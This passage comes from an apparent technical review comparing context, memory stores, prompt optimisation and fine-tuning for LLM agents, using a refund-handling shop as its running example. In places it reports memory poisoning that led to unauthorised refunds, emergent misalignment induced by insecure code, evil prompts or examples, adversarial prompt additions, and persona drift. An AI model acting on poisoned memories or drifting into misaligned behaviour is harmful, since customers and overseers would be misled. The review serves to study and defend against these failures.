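rule: Decline refund claims from day 31 and open a repair order. Pass injury cases to a colleague.
source: supervisor, after a wrong refund on 4 March
applies to: refund claims
tests: refund set, 12 March
review: 1 June, or when the refund policy changes
```

The source line is there because a summary can keep a claim and lose the fact that made it doubtful. If a customer insists that the shop pays refunds until day 60, a later summary may include only that refunds run until day 60. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, researchers found this fault in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions, so this step has direct experimental support. In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) also propose checking each new item against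 trusted facts before saving it and controlling who can use it, but they did not test this design in an experiment.

The line about where the rule applies helps stop the agent from applying a narrow lesson too widely. *RIZZ* (2026) describes a system with separate playbooks for narrow groups of tasks, for wider families of tasks and for the whole agent. A rule moves to a wider playbook only after it has helped in several groups. In such a system, the agent wouldn't apply a rule learned from refund claims to invoices without evidence that it helps there.

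Before accepting a change to the store, the developer runs the agent with the old and new versions on a fixed set of old tasks. The set should include requests that the agent ought to refuse and work unrelated to the change, because the harm in the experiments by Zhao and by Das appeared there. If a change breaks 5% of cases at random, a set of 60 tasks has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one broken case. The developer has to repeat any failed task to check whether the failure was chance, and update the expected answers when the shop's policy changes.

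Some systems that revise prompts already include this kind of check. GEPA, which Zhang and colleagues compared with ACE, scores its candidate prompts on a separate set of tasks. In one comparison, this scoring used 1,026 of its 1,455 runs, so checking every small edit could take a lot of computation. The check is a sensible proposal for stored memories, but none of the experiments described here compares the same memory store with and without it.

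Letting items expire has been tried, with weak results. MemoryBank, a system that gradually forgets old entries, succeeded in only 20% of rounds after the shopping site changed in Yin and Du's experiment, far below the 90% or so with checks against new results. On FrozenLake, clearing the memory at regular intervals let the agent explore again but also deleted records that were still correct. Lam and colleagues adopt a more flexible formula, which Huang and others proposed in 2025, for an item's remaining relevance:

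w = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

Here t is the time since the agent last successfully retrieved the item, η sets how quickly relevance declines, and κ sets the shape of the decline. The system deletes or archives the item when w falls below a threshold. With η at 90 days, κ at 1 and a threshold of 0.2, an unused item would expire after about 145 days.

This formula restarts a memory's expiry period each time the memory is used. An outdated refund rule that the agent retrieves every day would never expire, while the rule about injuries might disappear because injuries are rare. A review date is safer than automatic deletion, and a change in policy should trigger an immediate review.

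Finally, the developer keeps every version of the store so she can undo a bad change. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends that teams maintain an agent's context as a shared, versioned asset. It argues that bad context may go unnoticed for weeks, whereas a bad prompt shows up at once in a bad answer. Versioning is standard practice for software, but the paper proposes it for agents without testing it.

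Restoring the whole store to last month's version would also remove every good lesson added since then. If each item has an identifier, the developer can withdraw only the faulty one, then use the source lines to find any notes the agent derived from it. She also has to end sessions that still have the old text in their context. Correcting the store doesn't recover refunds the agent has already paid, so the harness should log which items it retrieved for each claim. The developer can then find the claims the faulty rule may have affected and have someone review them.

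## Choosing between context and fine-tuning

Notes and skills need regular upkeep, and the agent must reread them every session. The shop's developer could instead fine-tune the model on refund cases, so that it handles claims correctly without any added text. Before choosing, she needs to know how well each method works on questions the material doesn't answer directly, what happens when the agent learns something else later, and what each method costs.

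### Drawing conclusions from new facts

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts. They fine-tuned one copy on a set of documents and gave an unmodified copy documents from that set in its context. Both copies then answered questions whose answers could be inferred from the documents but were not stated in them.

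The facts had to be new, because otherwise the model could answer correctly from its original training. The largest dataset used real relations among 110 categories of animals and objects, with every noun, verb and adjective replaced by a made-up word. The documents might state that gruds (dogs) are abmes (mammals) and that abmes are rony (warm-blooded). The model then had to choose between "gruds are rony" and statements such as "gruds are zept". Other things in the dataset were zept, so the model couldn't find the answer by picking a word it had seen before.

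The gap between context and fine-tuning was biggest in a reversal test with ordinary English words. Berglund and colleagues had made the dataset from descriptions of fictional celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". The sentences gave the name first, while in the test the model saw the description and had to choose from four names. It chose correctly almost every time with the whole dataset in its context, but scored close to zero after plain fine-tuning.

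The fine-tuned model scored near zero, while guessing would score about 25%, so ignorance alone doesn't explain the result. The training data also covered a second group of celebrities, and some of the sentences about them put the description first. The fine-tuned model always preferred a name it had learned to write after a description, whichever description it was reading, and this bias partly explains its score.

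The way fine-tuning works probably explains the rest. It makes each token more probable given the tokens before it, so training on sentences that put a name before its description does little to make the name more probable after the description. For example, a model fine-tuned on sentences such as "The Korda kettle uses filter 118" may be unable to name the kettle that uses filter 118. When the sentence is in the context, attention heads can use both parts of it in whatever order the question mentions them.

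Context had a smaller advantage on other tests. It still beat fine-tuning on reversals of 100 made-up comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", but by less. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, the in-context score fell considerably, so unfamiliar words seem to make a long context harder to use. On the large made-up dataset, fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals. Other facts may have helped there, as knowing that eagles have wings helps someone guess that eagles are birds. When the documents gave only the larger category that a category belonged to, context helped very little. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse in context than after fine-tuning on some tests, including one that required chaining two statements together. All the models tested were from the Gemini 1.5 Flash family.

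They also found a way to improve fine-tuning. Before training, they had a model read the documents and write out what followed from them, then added these inferences to the training data. In one version the model rephrased and reversed single sentences, and in another it read the full dataset and linked each document to the rest. On the celebrity test, the fine-tuned model then did about as well as the model with everything in context, and on many parts of the large dataset it did better.

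The documents already implied these inferences, but the model no longer has to work them out when it answers. The shop could do the same with its refund limit. A model could use "refund up to day 30" to write that a claim on day 31 is too late, and that a customer who received a parcel on 1 March can claim until 31 March. Someone would have to check these sentences, because training would build any error into the weights.

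### Learning a pattern from many examples

Ghosh and colleagues compared fine-tuning with in-context learning on strings of symbols produced by invented grammars, and fine-tuning did better. They tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, using the same strings for both methods. Each model's score was the chance that it gave a randomly picked new, correct string a higher probability than a randomly picked string with a single mistake, so a model that had learned nothing would score 0.5.

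With enough examples, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. With 32 examples in context, the six model families averaged between 0.59 and 0.78. Fine-tuning also beat context for most models when both methods used the same number of examples, though three models with about 7 billion weights did nearly as well in context. Fine-tuning lost its advantage when the models were tested, without further fine-tuning or new examples, on languages with one to five of the grammar's rules changed. Both methods did well only on the language with one changed rule.

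The two papers tested different kinds of generalisation. A new string from the same grammar resembles the training strings, and fine-tuning directly makes such strings more probable. A reversed fact requires the model to use a sentence in a way it didn't practise in training. Ghosh and colleagues also used fairly small models that weren't trained to follow instructions, while Lampinen and colleagues mainly used a more capable model that was. One finding by Ghosh and colleagues does agree with the other paper's results. Learning from context was worst when the symbols were tokens the model had rarely seen in training.

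The number of examples probably also matters. In an exploratory test, Lampinen and colleagues taught the model an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. With few examples, putting them in context worked better than fine-tuning. Adding more examples barely changed the in-context score, but fine-tuning kept improving. A shop with ten sample claims should therefore start with context. If it has 5,000 correctly handled messages and wants replies of the same kind, fine-tuning is more likely to work well.

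### Rewriting the prompt instead of training

A developer can also use a large set of practice tasks to improve a prompt. GEPA is a program that does this automatically. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared it with reinforcement learning, a kind of fine-tuning that makes successful attempts more likely.

GEPA runs the current prompt on a few tasks and collects the attempts, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message. A language model uses these to identify what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. If the new version does better on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger set and adds it to a pool. It picks the next prompt to revise from those with the best score on at least one task, so a prompt that is mediocre on average can still be developed further if it handles one hard case well.

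One of the systems tested with GEPA answers questions by searching for documents twice. The original instruction for the second search was only to produce a query. GEPA's version added that the query should look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the first document gave the population of one parish and the question was about the whole region, the second query should be about the region.

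The comparison used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. GRPO is the reinforcement learning method, and these are the scores:

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer: checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA: getting help without revealing private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
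| IFBench: following instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math: mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME-2025: competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GRPO used 24,000 attempts for each task, and GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. The paper's claim that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer attempts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts.

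Most of GEPA's lead over GRPO comes from the two document-search tasks. On the other four, its average lead is less than one point, and it scored lower than GRPO on competition mathematics. GEPA also had more information, because it read written feedback while GRPO received only scores. Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects have run GRPO for hundreds of thousands of attempts, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap. The result is still useful to teams that can run only a few thousand attempts.

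A prompt can also remain useful after a switch to another model. Prompts that GEPA generated using Qwen3-8B, when used unchanged with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, raised its average score from 53.0 to 62.0. Fine-tuned weights can't simply be moved to a different model, so switching models would mean repeating the training.

### Learning several things in turn

In GEPA's own tests, each task had its own optimised prompt. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested GEPA and seven other methods with Qwen3-8B on a sequence of tasks. GEPA and ACE, the playbook system described earlier, changed only the text in the context. Four methods, including GRPO and SDFT, retrained all the weights. SDFT is a form of fine-tuning in which the model's previous version acts as a teacher and keeps the new version close to its earlier behaviour. The last two methods stored compressed information in other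 ways and learned little.

In the first experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer finance questions, then biology questions, with 500 training examples for each task. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40% during the finance stage and lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. With ACE, the finance score rose and fell in the same way, though slightly less sharply. Only SDFT finished with scores at or above the model's starting scores on all three tasks.

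This loss may come partly from the experiment's design. GEPA started each stage with the prompt from the previous one and rewrote it for the new task. The biology stage included no finance examples, so there was no way to see when a change hurt performance on finance. But because the weights stayed fixed, reloading a saved copy of the old finance prompt would have recovered the score.

Format may account for part of the loss too. The finance answers had to be in a box and the biology answers between a particular pair of tags, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero. Each task came with its own instruction, but the prompt carried over from biology came before it. Agrawal and colleagues showed that stray text can interfere badly with a format. They used GEPA to search for harmful additions to a mathematics prompt, and a few sentences of trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins cut GPT-5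 Mini's score from 76% to 10%. In most replies, the model copied the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in. Ordinary additions will rarely do so much damage, because this was a deliberate search for the worst text.

Separate skill files would avoid much of the problem, provided that the agent opens the right one. Suppose an agent scores 60% on finance questions with the finance file and 25% with the biology file. If it picks the right file 95% of the time, it would score 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 25% = 58.25%. If it picks correctly only 70% of the time, the score falls to 49.5%. The study didn't test this arrangement. A developer who fine-tunes can also keep separate weights for each task, so separate files don't show that text is inherently better at retention. Text files do take less storage and are easier to switch.

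The second experiment used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. GEPA learned the changed facts best, reaching a score of 0.24 by the last of three stages. Over those stages, its score on facts that hadn't changed fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Only 50 questions tested the unchanged facts, so the drop amounts to three questions. SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15, so this sort of damage isn't limited to prompts.

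The researchers suspected that some of the "changes" were only formatting edits, so they made a cleaner version of the test that also gave credit for partly correct answers. On that version, scores on unchanged facts stayed flat, and ordinary fine-tuning and SDFT neither taught the model the new facts nor damaged its recall of the old ones. GRPO and another weight-training method reached about 0.22 on the last stage, up from about 0.17 before training. The researchers don't mention GEPA or ACE when discussing the cleaner test, so the trade-off reported for those two may also be partly due to the noisy data. Looking up the current article when answering a question is the obvious way to handle facts that change, but none of the eight methods did this.

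A third experiment tested whether the methods could pick up a faint pattern over time. The model predicted from companies' annual reports whether each share price would rise or fall in the next 30 days. It trained on one year at a time, from 2015 to 2020. GEPA produced general advice on financial analysis that didn't help with later years. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%. Because the reports ended in 2020, the final figure can cover only one future year, with 50 test reports. Random guessing would get at least 31 of the 50 (62%) right about 6% of the time.

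The results for text were better when the tasks shared a procedure. In a simulated email program, an agent had to complete chains of steps, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. With a larger model, Qwen-32B, an ACE playbook built from earlier attempts raised success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. The 8-billion-weight model completed no three-step chains before fine-tuning, but it completed 40.0% after fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts. The study didn't give the smaller model a playbook, so we can't tell whether one would have helped it as much as fine-tuning did.

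Apart from ACE's results in the email program, all the findings come from one small model with its reasoning mode turned off. A larger model might follow a long, mixed prompt more reliably or recover better from a conflict between two formats. The paper cautions against treating its results as a final ranking of the methods.

### What the added text costs

Suppose the refund agent's instructions, notes and examples come to 8,000 tokens, and the company hosting the model charges $4 per million tokens of input. Both prices in this example are illustrative. Each call to the model then costs an extra 8,000 × $4/1,000,000 = $0.032. If a $500 training run would make the text unnecessary, it pays for itself after

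500/0.032 = 15,625 calls

Many hosting companies charge less for cached text, which they have recently processed and stored. At a tenth of the normal price, the text costs $0.0032 a call and the break-even point rises to 156,250 calls. A shop that makes 500 calls a day would break even in about a month without caching and about ten months with it. An agent usually makes several calls for each claim, so the break-even number of claims would be lower than the number of calls.

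Policy changes can alter this calculation because each one requires retraining. If the shop revises its refund rules every 90 days, it makes 45,000 calls between revisions. The text for those calls costs $1,440 at full price or $144 with caching, while retraining costs another $500. Fine-tuning therefore saves money if the shop pays full price for the text, but loses money if it uses caching. Editing the skill takes a few minutes, and a mistake in it is easy to find and correct. If a fine-tuned model has one bad rule, the developer can't delete just that rule and has to train again without it.

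Computing may account for the smallest share of the time and money spent on fine-tuning. In the eight-method study, no stage of weight training took more than an hour on a machine with eight H100 processors. Preparing correct examples and testing the new model on unrelated work can take much longer. A hosting company may also charge more to run a fine-tuned model, or may not allow fine-tuning of its best models.

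### Training a model to act as if it had read the prompt

A developer who has a good prompt can use context distillation to fine-tune a model so that it behaves the same way without the prompt. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes the simplest form, in which the same model is both "teacher" and "student". The teacher receives the prompt and the customer's message, while the student receives only the message. Training changes the student's weights until its probabilities match the teacher's.

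Context distillation trains a model on the replies that a prompt leads to, which differs from fine-tuning on the prompt itself. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an early account of the method, explains that training on a prompt makes a model expect more text like that prompt. For example, a model trained on the shop's refund procedure might get better at writing refund procedures.

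In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) distilled instructions, step-by-step reasoning and worked examples. On examples of turning questions into database queries, distillation beat ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples by 9%. Distilling several sets in turn also let them use more examples than the context window would hold.

In these earlier versions, the student usually learned from text that the teacher had written. But in use, it has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, therefore let the student write a reply without the prompt, and then compared the two models' probabilities at every token of that reply. They measured the difference with

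D = Σ s(y) ln(s(y)/t(y))

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens y, and s and t are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to each. Suppose that on a late claim the next word is either "refund" or "decline". The teacher, with the rule in its context, gives them 5% and 95%, and the student gives them 80% and 20%. D is then 0.8 ln(0.8/0.05) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.95), or about 1.91. If training brings the student to 10% and 90%, D falls to about 0.02.

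The researchers tested the method on medical questions, using a system prompt that another program had optimised. The last two columns show models that no longer had the prompt:

| Model | Untrained, no prompt | Untrained, with prompt | Earlier distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
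| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |

The students did better than the prompt they replaced, perhaps partly because they were trained on thousands of medical questions from the same dataset and the prompted model was not. The test had 500 questions, so the small gap between the two kinds of distillation for the 8-billion-weight model could be due to chance.

Ye and colleagues also applied the method to lessons that a model had written about its own attempts, which are much like the contents of a memory store. In the grid game FrozenLake, a model with 1.7 billion weights won 6.3% of games on its own, 20.2% with the lessons in its context and 26.5% after distillation. Its score on an unrelated instruction-following test hardly changed, from 67.3% to 67.1%, while the earlier kind of distillation lowered it to 65.1%.

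Distilling a prompt into a model's weights can make the model less accurate when it is given that prompt again. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave distilled models the prompt they had learned from. Accuracy fell in 8 of 14 combinations of model and task, and the prompt often turned correct answers into wrong ones. The usual training only affects how the distilled model behaves without the prompt, so nothing keeps its behaviour stable when the prompt is present. Wang and colleagues added a second training objective that keeps the model's answers with the prompt close to its answers without it. This reduced the damage in 12 of the 14 combinations.

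If the shop distils its refund skill, the developer should therefore remove the skill from the harness, or test the new model with it still installed. She should also test the model with a new 20-day limit in the context, because its weights would still favour 30 days and these experiments don't show which limit it would apply.

### Is context enough for lasting learning?

Continual learning is the problem of learning one thing after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Some of the disagreement about it is over what counts as learning.

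The case for context and memory is that most deployed agents mainly lack local information, such as a shop's own rules, which a few sentences can supply. Written instructions take effect at once, people can read and correct them, and another model can often use them. The model can also combine facts in its context in ways that fine-tuning on the same facts may not teach. On this view, GEPA's losses in the eight-method study come from keeping all the instructions in one prompt and rewriting it for each new task.

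Those who think lasting competence requires changes to the weights can reply that it is hard to store text so that a model finds and uses it. In the experiments with memory stores and skills, agents sometimes failed to find the right text or ignored it after reading it. Some abilities are also difficult to write down. A list of rules won't make someone fluent in a language, and thousands of examples may contain a pattern that nobody can state. Developers also rely on training for a model's general character, which has to be present even when the context contains no relevant note. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that prompt-based methods alone were insufficient in most of its settings.

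The evidence favours context over fine-tuning for supplying information and for teaching procedures built from abilities the model already has. It is weaker on whether large stores of text can replace training over many years of varied work, since the longest sequences in these studies had only a few stages. A fair test would run the same sequence three ways: with separately stored prompts that the agent must find itself, with separately stored weights, and with one set of weights trained throughout. The final tasks should need lessons from several stages at once, so that picking the right stored prompt or weights isn't enough to solve them.

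Dorovatas and colleagues propose using both methods at different speeds. An agent stores new experiences in a long-term memory and retrieves them into its context, so it can use them straight away. Periodically, when idle, it replays what it has stored and trains the useful parts into its weights. This slower step is meant to extract general skills, which would let the agent tidy its memory and look things up less often. They compare this design to a theory of human memory in which the hippocampus records events quickly and the cortex gradually absorbs what they have in common.

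The paper sets out a research programme but doesn't test a complete system. Ye and colleagues' distillation of lessons worked as a small version of the slow step, but they didn't repeat it over many rounds to see whether later lessons damaged earlier ones. The design would also make a bad lesson harder to remove once it reached the weights. An agent trained to pay late claims, for example, would keep paying them after someone deleted the note. It would be safer to train only on notes that have passed tests on new cases and stayed correct for some time.

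The shop's developer can use her test claims to decide, without settling the general question. If the agent still fails them with clear instructions and examples directly in its context, the model probably lacks an ability the task requires, and she should consider fine-tuning or a stronger model.

| Situation | Try first | Reason | When to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule or fact that may change, such as the 30-day limit | System prompt or memory store | An edit takes effect in the next session | The agent reads the rule and still breaks it: have the harness enforce it |
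| A procedure made of steps the model can already do | Skill | People can read, test and correct it | The agent fails with the skill in its context: fine-tune or use a stronger model |
| Questions that require combining several new facts | All the relevant facts in the context | Plain fine-tuning may not teach reversals or other inferences | The facts don't fit: fine-tune with checked inferences added |
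| Thousands of correct examples of one stable kind of task | Fine-tuning, compared with a good prompt | Fine-tuning continues to improve with more examples | New cases differ from the examples: add varied ones or use context |
| Several unrelated jobs | A separate skill for each | Rewriting one prompt for every job can undo earlier gains | The agent often opens the wrong skill: have the harness choose |
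| A long, stable prompt used in hundreds of thousands of calls | Context distillation | Training can cost less than sending the text each time | The policy changes often: keep the text and use caching |
| A small model that fails even with good instructions | Fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts | The model may lack the ability | Too few good attempts are available: use the stronger model |
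| A hosted model that the shop can't train or expects to replace | Context | Prompts and notes can move to another model | Test them again after every change of model |

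## Testing whether a disposition holds

The developer can list the right result for every test claim when she tests a rule or a procedure, but not when she tests a disposition, which should also show in cases nobody thought of. Suppose the shop wants its agent to admit uncertainty. The developer writes in the system prompt that the agent should say so when it doesn't know something and explain how the customer could find out. She adds two examples in which the order record has no delivery date and the agent says it can't tell when the parcel arrived. If the agent later says the same about another order with no delivery date, it may just be copying the examples.

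### Five tests for admitting uncertainty

A disposition that a model gets from text should appear in situations the text doesn't mention, last through a long session, survive contrary pressure and compaction, and return in a new session.

| Test | Sample probe | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| New situations | A customer asks whether a kettle's lid contains latex, and no document says | The agent guesses, although it admits not knowing a missing delivery date |
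| Long session | The same question after 5, 50 and 200 exchanges about other things | Guesses become more common |
| Contrary pressure | "You're the expert. Just say yes or no." | The agent gives a firm answer without any new information |
| Compaction | The same question just before and just after compaction | The agent guesses only afterwards |
| New session | The same question from another customer the next day | The agent guesses until someone repeats the text |

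Each test needs questions the agent can answer as well as questions it can't, because an agent that claims to be unsure about everything would otherwise pass. The developer can take the share of unanswerable questions on which the agent says it doesn't know and subtract the share of answerable questions on which it says the same. An agent that says it doesn't know on 90% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones scores 80 points, while an agent with shares of 95% and 85% scores 10.

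The probes shouldn't mention uncertainty, because an agent that promises to be honest about the limits of its knowledge may still guess about the kettle. The gap between what an agent says about itself and what it does can widen in long conversations. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models still described their assigned character correctly when asked directly, while their unprompted behaviour moved away from it.

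For the long session, the developer asks each probe in a copy of the session and then discards the copy. Otherwise an admission of uncertainty would stay in the context and act as a further example. She also runs the same session without the added text, since the agent's ordinary behaviour may change too. The share of the text's effect that remains at time t is

R = (yₜ − nₜ)/(y₀ − n₀)

where y is the score with the text and n the score without it. Suppose the scores are 80 and 30 at the start, and the first falls to 55 after 100 exchanges. If the score without the text is still 30, half the effect remains. If that score has fallen to 20, the text has kept 70% of its effect, and the session itself accounts for the rest of the drop.

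The test has to apply pressure without supplying evidence, because a firm answer is correct if the customer sends a photograph of a label listing the lid's materials. The developer also has to decide in advance whose instructions may override the trait, since an agent that stops hedging when a supervisor tells it to may be working as intended. A harder version of the test puts several confident guesses into the agent's earlier replies. Under the odds account of examples, these guesses count as evidence against the trait.

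The results of the last two tests depend on the harness as much as on the model. An agent with the text in its system prompt may pass the new-session test while one that received it in conversation fails. A memory store can carry the trait into a new session, but it can also carry a harmful lesson, such as a note that customers give confident answers higher ratings.

### Broad effects from a few examples

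Some evidence that context can shape character comes from base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants. In 2023, Lin and colleagues reported that a few examples in the prompt could make a base model behave like an assistant. This result fits the view that examples mainly select among behaviours a model can already produce.

More recent measurements suggest that a few examples have part of the effect of training. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares four worked question-and-answer pairs with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. To make the examples, the researchers had each model answer under a system prompt that asked for one of four traits, and kept the answers that passed an automatic check. The examples raised the trait score by 0.30 on average, and LoRA raised it by 0.57. On three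 small models, with 0.5 to 3 billion weights, the examples raised the score by 0.04 or less.

The strongest evidence that narrow examples can change a model's behaviour broadly comes from studies of harmful behaviour. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In October 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported that narrow examples in the context could also make a model broadly misaligned. If that is right, two examples about delivery dates could in principle affect how an agent talks about kettles, invoices or the weather.

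Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared three ways of making a model malicious. They used insecure code to fine-tune four models with 27 to 32 billion weights. They also gave the original models either a system prompt telling them to act evil or eight examples of evil answers to open questions. Another model scored how evil the replies to ordinary chat requests were, from 0 to 100. The averages were 17.5 with the eight examples, 27.7 after fine-tuning and 49.9 with the system prompt. These results suggest that directly describing a character can have a larger immediate effect than examples or training. The examples covered more than one narrow subject, so this doesn't repeat Afonin's test, and the comparison includes no score for the untouched models.

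These scores apply only to the first of the five tests. The examples came directly before each request, with no long session, compaction or attempt to talk the model out of its character in between. A trait that appears in the next reply, whatever the subject, can still be gone 50 replies later.

How broadly a disposition generalises may depend on format as well as subject. Li and colleagues rewrote fine-tuning data so that advice became code, or code became advice, without changing the content. The rate of broadly harmful answers fell by 52.5% on average. The experiment didn't test examples in a prompt, but the result is a good reason to vary the format of the probes. The shop's agent might admit uncertainty in a chat but still guess an unreadable total when it copies an invoice into a table.

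A character prompt can also have unintended effects. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested 12 personas on six models. Telling a model to act as a safety monitor raised its refusals on JailbreakBench, a set of attempts to get round safety training, from 53.2% to 70.9%. But expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 71.6% to 68.0% in their shortest form and to 66.3% in their longest. A mathematician persona led one model to get the probability of a simple dice roll wrong. The shop should therefore include ordinary refund claims among its tests of uncertainty.

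Two models that other developers had fine-tuned on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 refused 0% of the harmful requests, with or without the safety persona. Hu and colleagues think this fine-tuning had destroyed the original models' safety training, so the persona had nothing to strengthen. If so, a prompt for admitting uncertainty will work better on a model that can already roughly tell when it is likely to be wrong.

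### How a prompted character fades

In 2024, a different team, whose first author is also named Li, had copies of the open model LLaMA-2-70B talk to each other and found significant drift from their instructions within eight rounds. This is evidence against relying on context, even in short conversations. The team suggested that attention was responsible. As a conversation grows, the system prompt becomes a smaller share of the text available to the attention heads. A 300-token prompt makes up 30% of a 1,000-token context but only 1% of a 30,000-token one. Attention heads weight tokens unequally, so these shares don't measure the prompt's influence, and the team's explanation remains a hypothesis.

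The effect persists in models newer than LLaMA-2-70B. Leins and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about a day at school. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them by the student. After every four turns, four judge models used a standard questionnaire for observers to rate 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 54. In the 200 conversations without reminders, the average total fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

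That is a large drop for such short conversations, but the content of the messages may account for part of it. The friend's later messages never restated the student's character, and a chat that moves from lessons to evening plans may give the student fewer occasions to describe losing focus. The shop can avoid this problem by asking the same kind of unanswerable question at every stage, so that the opportunity to show the trait stays constant.

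Other speakers can also change a model's style without arguing against it. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They first had each model debate a copy of itself to see where its style settled, then paired different models. Claude Haiku mostly kept its own style, and its partners picked up some of its habits, such as commenting on the discussion itself. GPT-4.1 nano shifted much more easily towards its partner's style. So an agent that admits uncertainty among cautious colleagues may sound surer after an hour with a confident customer. A test with one scripted customer would miss this.

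In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) compared how well prompted and trained characters held when models were told to drop them. They gave three small open models 11 characters, including a sarcastic, a poetic and a loving assistant. Each model then answered 500 requests with an added instruction to drop any role-play, phrased in eight ways. A separate program, trained to recognise the 11 characters, tried to identify the character from each reply.

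Characters given by a system prompt often disappeared, and the models went back to sounding like a generic helpful assistant. Activation steering held up much better on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. The trained characters were the easiest to recognise on average across the three models. Another model, used to judge coherence, chose the trained version's reply over the prompted one's in 89.2% of comparisons for Llama 3.1 8B and 93.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 56.5% for Gemma 3 4B.

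The pressure in this test somewhat favours training. A model that stops being sarcastic when the user asks it to drop the act is following the latest instruction, which many deployers would want. For the trained model, the same instruction is ambiguous, because the researchers asked for the model's natural or real manner, which training had changed. The experiment is good evidence that training changes a model's default behaviour, but weaker evidence about whether a trait such as honesty holds under pressure, where the user asks the model for a particular false assurance rather than for it to stop performing.

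### Trained character moves too

Training doesn't fix a model's character in place either. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, collected 57 real working sessions, mostly in software engineering, from Claude Code and Codex users. They tested how far the sessions moved models from the cautious, impersonal manner that developers train into assistants. At chosen points they copied the session's context, used the copy to ask the model an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best, and then discarded the copy.

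As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and number of turns. A judge model gave each reply between 0 (drifted) and 3 (fully like an assistant). The drift gap is the average difference over the set P of questions p:

Δ = (1/|P|) Σ (score after filler − score after session)

In one pair of replies, the model said after the filler that it had no preferences and scored 3. After the real session, it chose Python and scored 0.

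Ding and colleagues used one session of 1,242 user turns to compare 23 models. They tested nearly all of them at 12 points, using five questions about coding. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23. These are some of the results:

| Model | After filler | After real session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.38 | 1.73 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.47 | 2.00 | 0.47 |
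| Mistral Small | 2.75 | 2.48 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

A small gap can mean that a model's disposition held or that the model already showed the behaviour being measured. Llama 3.3 70B kept its impersonal manner in both conditions, whereas Claude Opus 4.1 expressed preferences freely even after the filler, which left little room for an increase. The developer should therefore report both the agent's score at the start of a session and the change.

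The shift often came early, almost at once in some models and after tens of steps in others. Across the 57 sessions, the gap was already present at the first point measured and then shrank slightly. Compaction did not undo the shift, as the gap changed by an average of −0.03 over 169 compactions, within the ±0.08 that the researchers had set in advance as no meaningful change. The shift may persist because a summary of real work is still text about real work. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects moved the models about as far as the original sessions did, so the particular history seems to matter little.

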